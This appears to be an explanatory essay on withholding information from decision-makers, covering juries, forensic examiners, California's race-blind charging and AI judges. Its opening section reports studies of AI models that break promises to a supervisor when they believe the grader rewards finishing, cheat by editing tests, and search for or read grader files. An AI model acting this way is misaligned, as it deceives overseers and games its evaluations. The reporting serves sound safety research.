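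Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed those preferences. A model that cares only about users should follow the users' preference both times. The documents had to describe a conflict, because models that read about only one party's preference tended to assume others shared it.

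The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the conflict was with users or with OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against the leadership, choices changed much less between versions.

In another test, of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In the documents, either the grader rewarded honesty and OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, or the reverse. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

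| What the grader rewarded, according to the documents | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

This is strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted, although it comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The method also gave sensible results on models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one coding test, the original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the average shift rose only from 2 points in the original to 15 in the version that cheated.

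Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader but did not test models that knew nothing about it. Their results give some reason to doubt that ignorance would help. Before reading any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Without the documents, it apparently assumed that the task came first. It behaved much better after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, at least while it thought a grader was watching.

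Hiding the grader is also difficult. On tests designed to reveal this kind of behaviour, the o3 versions looked for the grader or read its files in up to a third of runs. A developer can lock those files away, and withholding the grading rules can stop a model from exploiting a particular flaw in them, such as a test that checks only for certain words. But the scores a model receives in training still show what the grader generally rewards.

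### When does an agent gain from observing something?

Whether knowing the grader's preferences helps a model depends on what the model is trying to achieve. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what and special points mark an agent's decision and its utility. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the agent observes that variable before acting.

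Write V for the highest expected utility the agent can reach. Observing a variable X has value if

V(X observed) > V(X not observed)

By Good's theorem, observing a variable for free never lowers the highest expected utility an agent can achieve. Everitt and colleagues prove that you can tell whether the observation can raise it from the arrows in a causal diagram of the decision problem alone. Roughly, the variable must be able to reveal something about the utility that the agent's other observations don't, and the agent's decision must affect that utility.

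If a model's utility is its score, the grader's preference affects that utility directly, so the model gains by finding it out, and hiding it restrains the model. If its utility is how well the work serves the user, and it already knows exactly what the user wants, hiding the grader's preference changes nothing. But if the model is unsure what the user wants, the grader's preference may be a useful clue, and hiding it could make the model serve the user worse.

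The value of an observation is separate from its influence. In one of the paper's examples, a university predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which school a student attended, and the school affects the student's grades. A predictor that sees the school gains nothing from also seeing race, but race already influences its predictions through the school. If the university hides the school, that influence disappears, but seeing race would now improve the predictions, so the predictor would use any proxy for it.

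Hiding a variable also doesn't stop an agent from trying to change it. A system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks may gain by making users' opinions more extreme, even if it never observes those opinions, because they affect what users click on. Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from each user's original preferences, so that changing someone's opinions would gain it nothing.

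These diagrams help only if the designer knows what affects what. They show which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, so the designer can't use them to judge whether the benefit of hiding a grader's preferences outweighs the harm when a model would have used them well.

### Systems that do not model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant considered withholding far more, arguing that AI systems might be safer if they did not model people at all. In their example, an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and human reviewers like the result. Their approval is good evidence that the design works if the AI has no information about how people judge designs. It is weaker evidence if the AI can predict what will impress them, because the AI may have produced a design that is better at winning approval than at moving passengers. A system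 with little information about people would also be less able to manipulate them.

However, such a system knows less about what people want. It wouldn't know how far passengers will walk to a bus stop, or that they avoid badly lit stations at night. Its designers would have to state all of this in the task, and the system could overlook anything they forgot. The restriction also limits human oversight, because people reveal things about themselves when they correct a system's reasoning.

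Withholding information about people is more practical for a narrow system, such as one that learns to design engine parts from physical simulations, than for a language model. Almost everything a language model reads was written by people for other people, so removing all the text that teaches it about them would leave too little to train on.

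## Does a decision-maker notice what is missing?

A decision-maker can still guess at a fact that has been hidden from it. The omission can itself be evidence, because somebody had a reason for it. How much weight it deserves depends on who left the fact out and why, but people and language models often fail to take this into account.

### Why silence can reveal everything

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that a sceptical audience can make people reveal what they would rather hide. Suppose restaurants have hygiene grades from 1 to 5, all equally common. A restaurant can hide its grade but can't lie about it. Customers spend more when they think the grade is higher.

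1. If no restaurant shows its grade, customers assume the average, which is 3. Restaurants with a 4 or a 5 gain by showing theirs.
2. Customers then work out that a silent restaurant has a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. Restaurants with a 3 now gain by showing theirs.
3. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, an average of 1.5, so restaurants with a 2 show theirs as well.
4. Only restaurants with a 1 are still silent. Customers who see no grade assume the worst, and they are right.

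In what economists call unravelling, customers end up knowing every restaurant's grade even though no law requires restaurants to show it. The argument assumes that showing a grade is free, that customers know every restaurant has one, and that they draw the right conclusion when a restaurant doesn't show its grade.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a simple laboratory game. Senders with private information chose whether to disclose it to receivers, who then had to act. Unravelling stopped partway, with senders disclosing favourable information and withholding unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown.

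The researchers also asked the players what they expected. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions. So they seem to have stayed silent because they correctly expected receivers to judge silence too favorably. In the restaurant example, suppose customers treat silence as a grade of 2.5. Restaurants with a 1 or a 2 then do best to stay silent, and customers overrate them by one grade on average.

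Receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. Most jurors also lack this feedback, since they serve rarely and never learn what the missing evidence would have shown. An article on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when information is withheld.

### Who made the gap

A gap supports a hypothesis h if it is more likely when h is true than when h is false. What matters is the ratio

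P(gap | h) / P(gap | not h)

If the ratio is 1, the gap carries no information about h.

Suppose a patient sues a hospital, and the file contains no nurse's log for the night in question. Suppose also that hospitals keep such logs for half of their patients, and that half of those logs would damage the hospital's case. A judge's conclusion should depend on why the log is missing.

| Why the file has no log | Chance that a damaging log exists |
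|---|---|
| A rule keeps all such logs out of court | 25% |
| The hospital chooses what to hand over | 33% |
| The hospital chooses, and hospitals keep a log for every patient | 100% |

Under the rule, every file lacks a log, so the judge learns nothing from the gap and the chance of a damaging log stays at 25%. A hospital that can choose will hand over only the helpful logs, which exist in 25% of cases. Another 50% of cases have no log, and the last 25% have a damaging one, so the hospital is withholding a damaging log in a third of the cases where the judge sees none. If hospitals keep a log for every patient, a missing log has no innocent explanation and the unravelling argument applies in full.

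If a hospital chooses to hide a log and the judge assumes a rule excluded it, the judge rewards the hospital for hiding it. The opposite mistake, blaming the hospital when a rule kept the log out, punishes it for something it did not do.

A neutral rule also has to leave the same gap in every file. If a clerk blacks out criminal convictions, only the files of people with convictions have black bars, so the bar reveals most of what it was meant to hide. In *Gray v. Maryland* (1998), prosecutors had replaced the names of alleged accomplices in a confession with the word "deleted". The US Supreme Court held that this did not solve the problem it had identified in *Bruton*, because jurors could easily guess that the word meant the defendant.

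The law sometimes forbids drawing an inference from missing information even when an interested party withheld it. Jurors in American criminal trials may not treat a defendant's decision not to testify as evidence of guilt. This resembles policy-based exclusion, because the silence may well be informative, but the right to stay silent would offer little protection if using it counted against the defendant.

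### What jurors do with a gap

American courts usually keep insurance out of injury trials. Diamond and Salerno explain in *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* that this is partly to avoid discouraging people from buying it. But jurors have reason to think insurance is relevant, because their job is to compensate the plaintiff, and there may seem to be less to compensate if an insurer has already paid the medical bills. Lawyers' fees could be a reason to award more, since American plaintiffs typically pay their own lawyers and an award that exactly covers the injury would leave them short.

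Researchers seldom hear what jurors say about this. An early project at the University of Chicago recorded a few juries, but playing a tape at a judicial conference caused an uproar, and new legislation banned recording federal juries. The main exception is a court in Pima County, Arizona, which let a research team videotape the deliberations of 50 civil juries.

Diamond and Vidmar (2001) drew on forty of those recordings in *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics*. They call the courts' approach "blindfolding" and argue that it wrongly assumes jurors won't consider a topic unless somebody raises it at trial. Diamond (2003) cites their work in *Truth, Justice, and the Jury* and writes that jurors often discuss insurance, but that courts are reluctant to instruct them about it.

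Forbidden topics also come up quite often in mock juries, according to a JD Supra article based on experience with mock trials. The article notes that there has been little academic research on this.

None of this shows how often talk of insurance changes an award, since jurors may mention it and then agree to disregard it. Asking them afterwards would not settle the question. Diamond and Salerno note that jurors are poor at reporting whether a discussion affected their verdict, particularly when the judge had told them not to consider the subject.

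When jurors aren't told a fact, they may guess at it, and the guess can do more harm than the fact would have. *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare* (Diamond, 2006) describes jurors deciding between a death sentence and prison. If nobody mentions parole, they may assume that a murderer who is spared will soon be free. In Diamond's research with Jonathan Casper, 22% of jurors predicted release in less than ten years, and 56% in less than twenty. A juror who believes this has a reason to vote for death that the truth might remove. In *Simmons v. South Carolina* (1994), the Supreme Court held that if prosecutors argue that a defendant will be dangerous in future, and a life sentence would rule out parole, the defence may have the jury told so.

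Jurors also miss gaps in the evidence that should affect their verdict. In an experiment by Thomas Pyszczynski and colleagues, a defence lawyer promised an alibi witness who never appeared. Mock jurors who heard the promise leaned less towards guilt than those who did not, although the broken promise should, if anything, have made them suspicious. This effect disappeared when the prosecutor drew attention to the missing witness. An opponent can therefore help a jury notice a gap, provided the opponent knows that something is missing.

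Hiding a topic should work best when jurors would not think of it themselves. In American price-fixing cases, for example, the judge automatically triples the jury's award, which few jurors would guess. In *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, Diamond and Casper (1992) found that mock jurors who were told about the tripling reduced their awards to avoid giving the plaintiff a windfall. Telling them not to do this without explaining why had no effect, but jurors were more likely to follow an instruction that came with an explanation.

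Insurance is different because almost everyone knows that drivers have it. Diamond and Vidmar likewise distinguish conditions where blindfolding is likely to help from those that need another approach. When a topic is familiar, a judge might do better to mention it and explain why it shouldn't affect the award.

### Do language models notice that they can't answer?

Language models most easily notice a gap when it makes a question unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested when 20 leading models would abstain, or decline to give a definite answer, on 20 sets of questions. Some questions had no known answer, some left out a necessary detail, and others rested on a false premise or outdated information.

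Making models larger did little to help them abstain. Extra training in reasoning made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training had focused on. This may be because such training rewards models for reaching answers and rarely includes problems that have no answer.

Models may have the information they need to recognize an unsolvable problem and not use it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet fail to abstain.

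Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) provides some newer evidence. Xu gave four models claims from a fact-checking dataset, along with the evidence human annotators had collected for each claim. The models chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence.

In the dataset, 35 of the claims are labelled as lacking enough evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra still classified 9% of them as supported or refuted, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Small 4 each did so for 20%, and gpt-oss-120b for 29%. With only 35 claims, these figures are rough, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Terra runs from 3% to 22%. Xu turned the models' reasoning off or down where possible, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before deciding.

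Recent models often recognise that they have too little information, at least when they can answer "not enough evidence", which an AI judge that must name a winner cannot do.

### Verdicts against evidence the judge has listed

Xu's main experiment used 150 claims labeled "conflicting evidence" in the dataset. One was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear tight-fitting masks for long periods. A panel of three older models voted "refuted", with average confidence of 96%.

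The four newer models also gave many one-sided verdicts. Xu then had each model list the evidence for and against the claim. A fresh copy of the model received that list and the original evidence, then gave the verdict.

| Judge | One-sided verdicts | One-sided verdicts after listing the evidence | Share of the latter where the list included evidence against the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18% | 67% |
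| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 22% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 39% | 47% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 25% | 35% |

Listing the evidence helped three of the four models, and the small rise for Mistral Small 4 could be chance. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts, but it also wrongly reported a conflict for 11 more of the 100 claims whose evidence pointed one way.

The instructions had a larger effect. Xu's standard prompt described in detail when to choose "conflicting evidence" and gave three worked examples. When a plainer prompt only named and briefly explained the four verdicts, the models gave one-sided verdicts on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

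Some of these verdicts may not have been mistakes. "Refuted" is a defensible answer to a general claim that masks cause hypoxia. Two people reviewed 20 of the claims, and there was none whose conflict they both thought should be left unresolved, so the dataset's labels are questionable. Judges in court also have to rule for one side after hearing evidence from both. A list that includes opposing evidence cannot show whether the model ignored that evidence or judged it weaker.

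The models had at least not overlooked the other side. In a separate session, Xu asked them only whether the evidence contained material both for and against the claim. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 answered yes, with quotations from each side, for 66% and 62% of the claims on which they had given a one-sided verdict. When a one-sided verdict had been correct, they answered yes only 8% and 12% of the time. (The other two models failed a check on whether this question measured what it was meant to.)

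Adding more judges only partly solves the problem. The panel of older models gave one-sided verdicts on 19% of the conflicting claims, and in about half of those cases one model had voted for "conflicting evidence" but was outvoted. Letting a single such vote decide the verdict reduced the rate of one-sided verdicts to 10%, but it also lowered the panel's accuracy on clear claims from 78% to 67%.

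### When one party chooses what the judge reads

A company that supplies the documents for an AI judge in a dispute can provide a file that looks complete but supports only one answer. None of these tests covers that case. An unanswerable question makes it visible that information is missing, and Xu's conflicting claims came with the evidence on both sides.

A judge can't detect missing evidence by reading the file more carefully. Xu used evidence that people had already collected, partly because a search might have missed the opposing evidence, and a one-sided verdict would then have been correct on the record the model saw. To suspect a gap, the judge has to consider who assembled the file and what such a file normally contains. For example, if a hospital keeps a log for every patient but has not produced this one, something may be missing.

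The results described earlier suggest that AI judges often fail to make such allowances unless prompted. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, judges let outdated citations pass because an incomplete record listed no replacement, even though they had been shown the replacement. GPT-5-nano usually abandoned its original view when Suttle and Lillis gave it an argument for only one side.

If the company has access to the same model, it can also rehearse by trying different selections of documents until one produces the verdict it wants. Ten optional documents allow 1,024 selections, which software could test in bulk. Nobody can rehearse with the actual jurors in a case. An AI judge also doesn't become more suspicious with experience unless its developer trains it on cases in which the missing documents later came to light, or gives it a record of those cases.

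The most direct protection is to let the other side see the file and add to it, as the prosecutor did by pointing out the missing alibi witness. This fails when the other side doesn't know a document exists, or when there is no other side, for example when a job applicant submits their own references.

A court or developer could also tell the model that something is missing and why, but none of the studies discussed here tested this. The closest evidence comes from Shah and colleagues' warning that the record was incomplete, which helped most of their judges but also brought back false alarms. That warning did not give a reason for the gaps, and no interested party had created them. Jurors follow instructions better when the instructions are explained, which is encouraging, but this may not carry over to models.

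A notice that information has been removed could backfire if it appeared only in some files. Telling a judge that a rule has removed a defendant's convictions reveals that the defendant has some. A safer notice would appear in every file and say that the court never includes convictions, whether or not the defendant has any.

To test such notices, researchers could give a model the same hospital file with no explanation for the missing log, with a notice that a rule removes all logs, or with a notice that the hospital chose to leave the log out. A good judge should be more suspicious when the hospital chose, but only somewhat. Suppose hospitals keep logs for half of their patients, half of those logs are damaging, and hospitals withhold only the damaging ones. The chance that a damaging log exists is then 33% when the hospital chose, compared with 25% when a rule removed all logs, so a model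 that became much more suspicious would also be making a mistake.

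## How can information be held back and released later?

Telling a decision-maker that information is missing helps little if the wrong information was withheld. In a jury trial, the judge decides what evidence the jurors see, so they don't have to ignore what the judge excludes. A judge sitting without a jury has to ignore excluded evidence after seeing it, and the experiments on judges showed that they often fail to do this. An AI judge that redacts its own case file has the same problem, because whatever it removes has already been in its context.

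Gatekeepers sometimes miss information they should have removed, and the decision-maker may notice. In Yolo County, California, software removes signs of race from police reports before prosecutors read them. According to Route Fifty's *Taking Race Out of Criminal Charges* (2021), the prosecutors mark a redaction as bad if it left in a name or neighbourhood, and the office drops the case from the blind programme.

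A gatekeeper may also remove something the decision-maker needed, which is harder to catch because the people who receive the filtered material haven't seen the original. American courts have lawyers put excluded evidence on the record so that an appeal court can check the ruling. Another remedy is to withhold the information only until the decision-maker has committed to a view, and then show it.

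### Sequential unmasking

In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent American lawyer. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had noticed some real similarities and then begun to read features of Mayfield's prints into the blurred one.

The cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed a way to prevent such errors in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), a letter to a forensic science journal. Under their procedure, linear sequential unmasking, a fingerprint examiner works in a fixed order:

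1. Examine the print from the crime scene without seeing the suspect's, and record its features.
2. Look at the suspect's print and compare the two.
3. Record any change to the original description. The procedure limits which changes the examiner may make.

Without those limits, an examiner could still add features suggested by the suspect's print, as long as the paperwork was in order.

In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka expanded the procedure to experts who don't compare samples. The expert never sees information that is irrelevant to the task, and always starts with the evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a pathologist who examines the body before learning anything else. The remaining information follows in an order that depends on how biasing, objective and relevant each item is. These criteria can conflict. When experts identify air-crash victims by their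 teeth, a missing person's dental records are essential, which is a reason to show them early, but they are also biasing, because an expert who has seen them knows what to look for.

Plenty of evidence shows that context sways examiners. In one well-known test, five fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had matched years before. When they were told that the pair was the FBI's Mayfield error, four of them changed their answer. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Examiners also often receive such context. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) cites research in which fingerprint experts learned about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time.

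Software can also supply misleading context. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches. They rated a face as more similar if it came with a note that the person had committed similar crimes, or with a score indicating that the software had found a close resemblance. The researchers had assigned the notes and scores at random.

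Most of this research demonstrates the problem but doesn't test the remedy. Many practitioners object that experience protects them from bias, which Dror rejects for much the same reasons that Schauer gave about judges. A more practical objection is that investigators may need context to know where to look. If they don't know that a neighbour heard shots, they may not search for cartridge cases. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of the research, finds it unclear how the expanded procedure could work at crime scenes.

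The hardest objection to withholding context is that it can be real evidence. Suppose a child dies in the care of the mother's boyfriend, and such deaths are more often homicides. A pathologist who ignores this will be less accurate. But a court usually hears about the boyfriend separately, so if the pathologist has also relied on that fact, the court may count it twice.

Suppose homicide and accident start out equally likely. The medical findings are twice as common in homicides as in accidents, and it is three times as common for the carer to be a boyfriend. If the two facts are independent, the correct odds of homicide are six to one. If the pathologist has already used both facts to reach six to one, and the jury takes this for a purely medical opinion and multiplies by three again for the boyfriend, the odds become 18 to one. Blinding the pathologist can therefore improve the verdict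 even if the pathologist weighs everything perfectly. Dror calls a similar process, in which each biased judgment becomes evidence for the next, a "bias snowball".

### Race-blind charging

Prosecutors in California now use a version of this procedure when deciding whether to charge someone with a crime. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes the first pilot, which began in San Francisco in 2019. Software removed race, places, and hair and eye colour from police reports, and replaced each name with a label such as "Victim 1" so that a prosecutor could still follow who had done what.

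The prosecutor read the redacted report and recorded a provisional decision. A day or two later, the same prosecutor saw the full file, including any photographs and video, and made the final decision. A prosecutor who changed the decision had to explain why. The first decision probably biases the second towards it, as old scores did with AI judges, but here that effect is part of the purpose.

To test the redaction, a member of the research team read pairs of redacted reports, only one of which involved a Black suspect, and correctly identified that report 70% of the time. A statistical model given only the alleged crimes would have been right 63% of the time, and one given the unredacted reports 92%. But a model given the redacted reports reached 75%, so the redacted reports still contained clues that the human reader had missed.

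Blind review had no detectable effect on how often prosecutors filed charges. They charged 57% of the suspects whose cases went through it and 52% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the cases, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated that blind review multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 1.4. They had found little sign of racial bias in that office beforehand, so there may have been little bias to remove. The pilot was also small, with just over 400 blind reviews. Prosecutors could skip the blind stage, so the comparison was not fully random.

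The prosecutors' own changes of mind were much larger:

| Provisional decision | Finally charged | Finally dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Charge or probably charge | 187 | 95 |
| Dismiss or probably dismiss | 49 | 85 |

After seeing the full file, prosecutors reversed their initial decisions in 35% of cases, and the share of cases they wanted to charge fell from 68% to 57%. These changes can't be attributed solely to learning a suspect's race, because the second stage also added video, photographs and new reports. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may have been harsher towards people whose names were withheld, or may have expected the full file to be more incriminating than it was. Some may also have said "probably charge" when unsure, to avoid having to explain a later switch to charging.

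### California's statewide rule

Since January 2025, California law has required every county and city prosecutor to review cases this way. Offices may exempt some cases, including homicides, sex crimes, domestic violence and fights caught on video. They must record every change between the two decisions and the reason for it, and disclose both on request once the case is over. In August 2026, the Commission on State Mandates ruled that the state must reimburse local agencies for most of the new work (*Race-Blind Charging, 24-TC-07*, 2026). Santa Clara County alone expected to spend about $4.3 million in the 2025–26 financial year. Poggio's *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (2025) reports that prosecutors have told the software's developers blind review adds about 20% to the time a case takes.

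The blind stage settles only whether to charge someone. Prosecutors choose the specific charges after seeing the full file, and that may be the more important decision. In a study of 36,659 people in the federal system, Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi traced much of the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences to prosecutors' use of charges with mandatory minimum sentences.

Half of California's 58 counties told researchers in early 2025 that they used bc2, a free program that redacts with a language model. It handled at least 119,030 cases that year. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested the program, which they had helped to develop, on police reports from across the country. In 3.3% of reports, the latest version missed something that the law requires to be removed. The rate was 6.7% when they included missed places, which bc2 also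 tries to remove, down from 30.0% before they corrected faults found in testing. Because they used the same reports to find the faults and measure the improvement, the true rate could be somewhat higher.

Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7% of cases. The researchers found a higher rate partly because they tested longer reports and counted some borderline details as misses. But prosecutors probably also overlook some leaks or don't report them, so complaints are not a reliable way to estimate a gatekeeper's error rate.

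Even perfect redaction leaves clues about a suspect's race. Walia and colleagues estimated how often someone could pick out the non-white suspect from two cases in the same county, one with a white suspect and one with a non-white suspect. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information available | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full report | 82% |
| Report without what the law says to remove | 70% |
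| Report without what bc2 tries to remove | 63% |
| Only basics such as the county and the alleged offence | 53% |

If the last row shows the least a prosecutor must know, the law's redactions leave about 60% of the avoidable clues and bc2's leave about a third. Most of bc2's improvement over the law comes from removing places and more physical details. These figures come from a model that used another AI system's ratings of each report, and an experienced prosecutor might do better or worse.

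A larger study should show whether any of this changes decisions. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a randomised trial, also called *Blind Justice*, with a planned 49,000 cases in five offices. It mainly tests whether blind review narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic suspects and everyone else. It also tests whether removing names makes prosecutors less sympathetic and so raises charges for all. In September 2026 Walia and colleagues wrote that the trial had finished but did not give its results.

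Some public defenders doubt that race-blind charging will matter much. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender of Alameda County, told Poggio that the cases still come from overpoliced neighbourhoods and that prosecutors will eventually learn the suspect's race anyway. Others in his field want prosecutors to consider race as a reason for leniency, which prosecutors can't do without knowing it. Walia and colleagues raise the possibility that if most suspects in a county belong to one group, a prosecutor may assume every suspect is a member of it and treat them all equally badly.

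### Running the same test on an AI judge

Developers can put an AI judge through both stages and avoid the main weakness of the San Francisco comparison, which is that prosecutors learned the suspect's race at the same time as they saw the video. A developer can prepare two files that differ in a single item and give each to a fresh copy of the language model.

1. Choose the item to test, and prepare every case file with and without it.
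2. Have one copy of the model decide from the blinded file and another from the full file. Ask for a probability as well as a verdict.
3. Repeat both several times. Even with identical files, a model's verdicts can differ from run to run, and only disagreement beyond that level counts as an effect of the item.
4. Compare the results case by case, because an average can hide changes in opposite directions.

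This measures how much the item influences the judge. To learn whether the influence improves its judgments, the developer also needs cases with a known right answer.

Suppose an audit covers 1,000 such cases and the item changes the verdict in 60. The blind verdict is right in 35 of these and the informed verdict in 25, so hiding the item seems to prevent a net ten errors. The other 940 cases don't affect the comparison because both verdicts are the same. But even if the item made no difference to accuracy, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. If the audit covered 4,000 cases and the split were 140 to 100, chance would produce one at least that uneven in only about one in a hundred audits. So when an item rarely changes the verdict, it takes a large audit to tell whether hiding it improves accuracy.

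A developer can find errors by comparing the judge's probabilities with known outcomes. If a criminal record raises the judge's odds of guilt by more than those outcomes justify, the developer could hide the record and account for it afterward with the formula described earlier.

A developer could instead show one copy the blinded file, record its verdict, and then give the same copy the full file, as California does with prosecutors. This tests the two-stage procedure itself, but it measures the withheld item's effect less accurately, because the model's first verdict may anchor its second and make the item look less influential than it is.

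### What the comparison misses

A small difference between the two verdicts can mean that the item hardly matters, or that proxies for it had already influenced the blind verdict. The developer can check for proxies as Walia and colleagues did, by testing how well another model guesses the hidden item from the blinded file. The difference can also be small when two items convey similar information. If a file contains both a conviction and a letter from a parole officer, removing either may change nothing, and the developer would have to remove both to see their influence.

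The comparison also can't detect errors that are already in the file. If a police officer described the same behaviour as "aggressive" in one suspect and "upset" in another, the blind and informed judges both read the officer's version.

Known outcomes can be incomplete or biased. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan, so an audit of past loans leaves out everyone it rejected. The recorded outcome may itself be a biased decision, like the hospital admissions discussed earlier. And because an audit uses existing files, it can't show whether people would stop making repairs or talking frankly to their lawyers once they knew that a judge would see the evidence.

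The reasons a judge gives for changing its verdict need separate checking. California requires prosecutors to explain a changed decision, and a developer could ask an AI judge to do the same. But the models that preferred texts with a recent date seldom mentioned the date, so the record of which verdicts changed is more reliable than the explanations.

### When the decision-maker can look it up

American judges tell jurors not to research a case online. An AI judge with access to web search could also find what the gatekeeper removed, and removing names may not prevent this if the file describes an unusual crime. Auditors are especially likely to face this problem because they need past cases with known outcomes, and those outcomes may be on the web.

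Researchers who test AI forecasting on past events limit a model's searches to pages from before the outcome, but later information can still get through. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and allowed only pages from January to September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. Websites often update a page without changing its date, or surround an old article with new comments and links.

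Search results can reveal later events even when every page is correctly dated and contains no later information, because today's search engine chooses which old pages to show. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the top results included an article on how the Electoral College works. Hardly anyone would have connected the two before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

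The choice of test cases can also leak the outcome. Suppose researchers in 2025 give a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the test date, and knows that the researchers already have the answer, can infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found a similar flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another. An audit of ten-year loans made in 2022 would have the same flaw if it included only loans whose outcome was known by 2026. None of those loans could have run its full term, so many would be defaults.

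The simplest protection is to turn off search until the judge has recorded its blind verdict. If the judge needs search, Paleka and colleagues suggest limiting it to sources with reliable dates or to a saved archive from the right period. They also suggest an older or simpler search method to keep later knowledge from affecting how results are ranked, though it may find much less. A developer should also keep a log of the judge's searches, since a search for the defendant's name would show that the blinding had failed.

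Another approach is to let the model answer and then check what information it used. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) breaks a forecaster's reasons into claims, works out when each became known, and builds the final forecast only from claims that were known before the cutoff date. The paper reports that substantial later information leaked in when models were told to ignore later events, and also when they used unfiltered search. Checking claims should catch later facts that the model cites, but it is less likely to catch knowledge that the model uses without mentioning it, as the models told to simulate ignorance apparently did.
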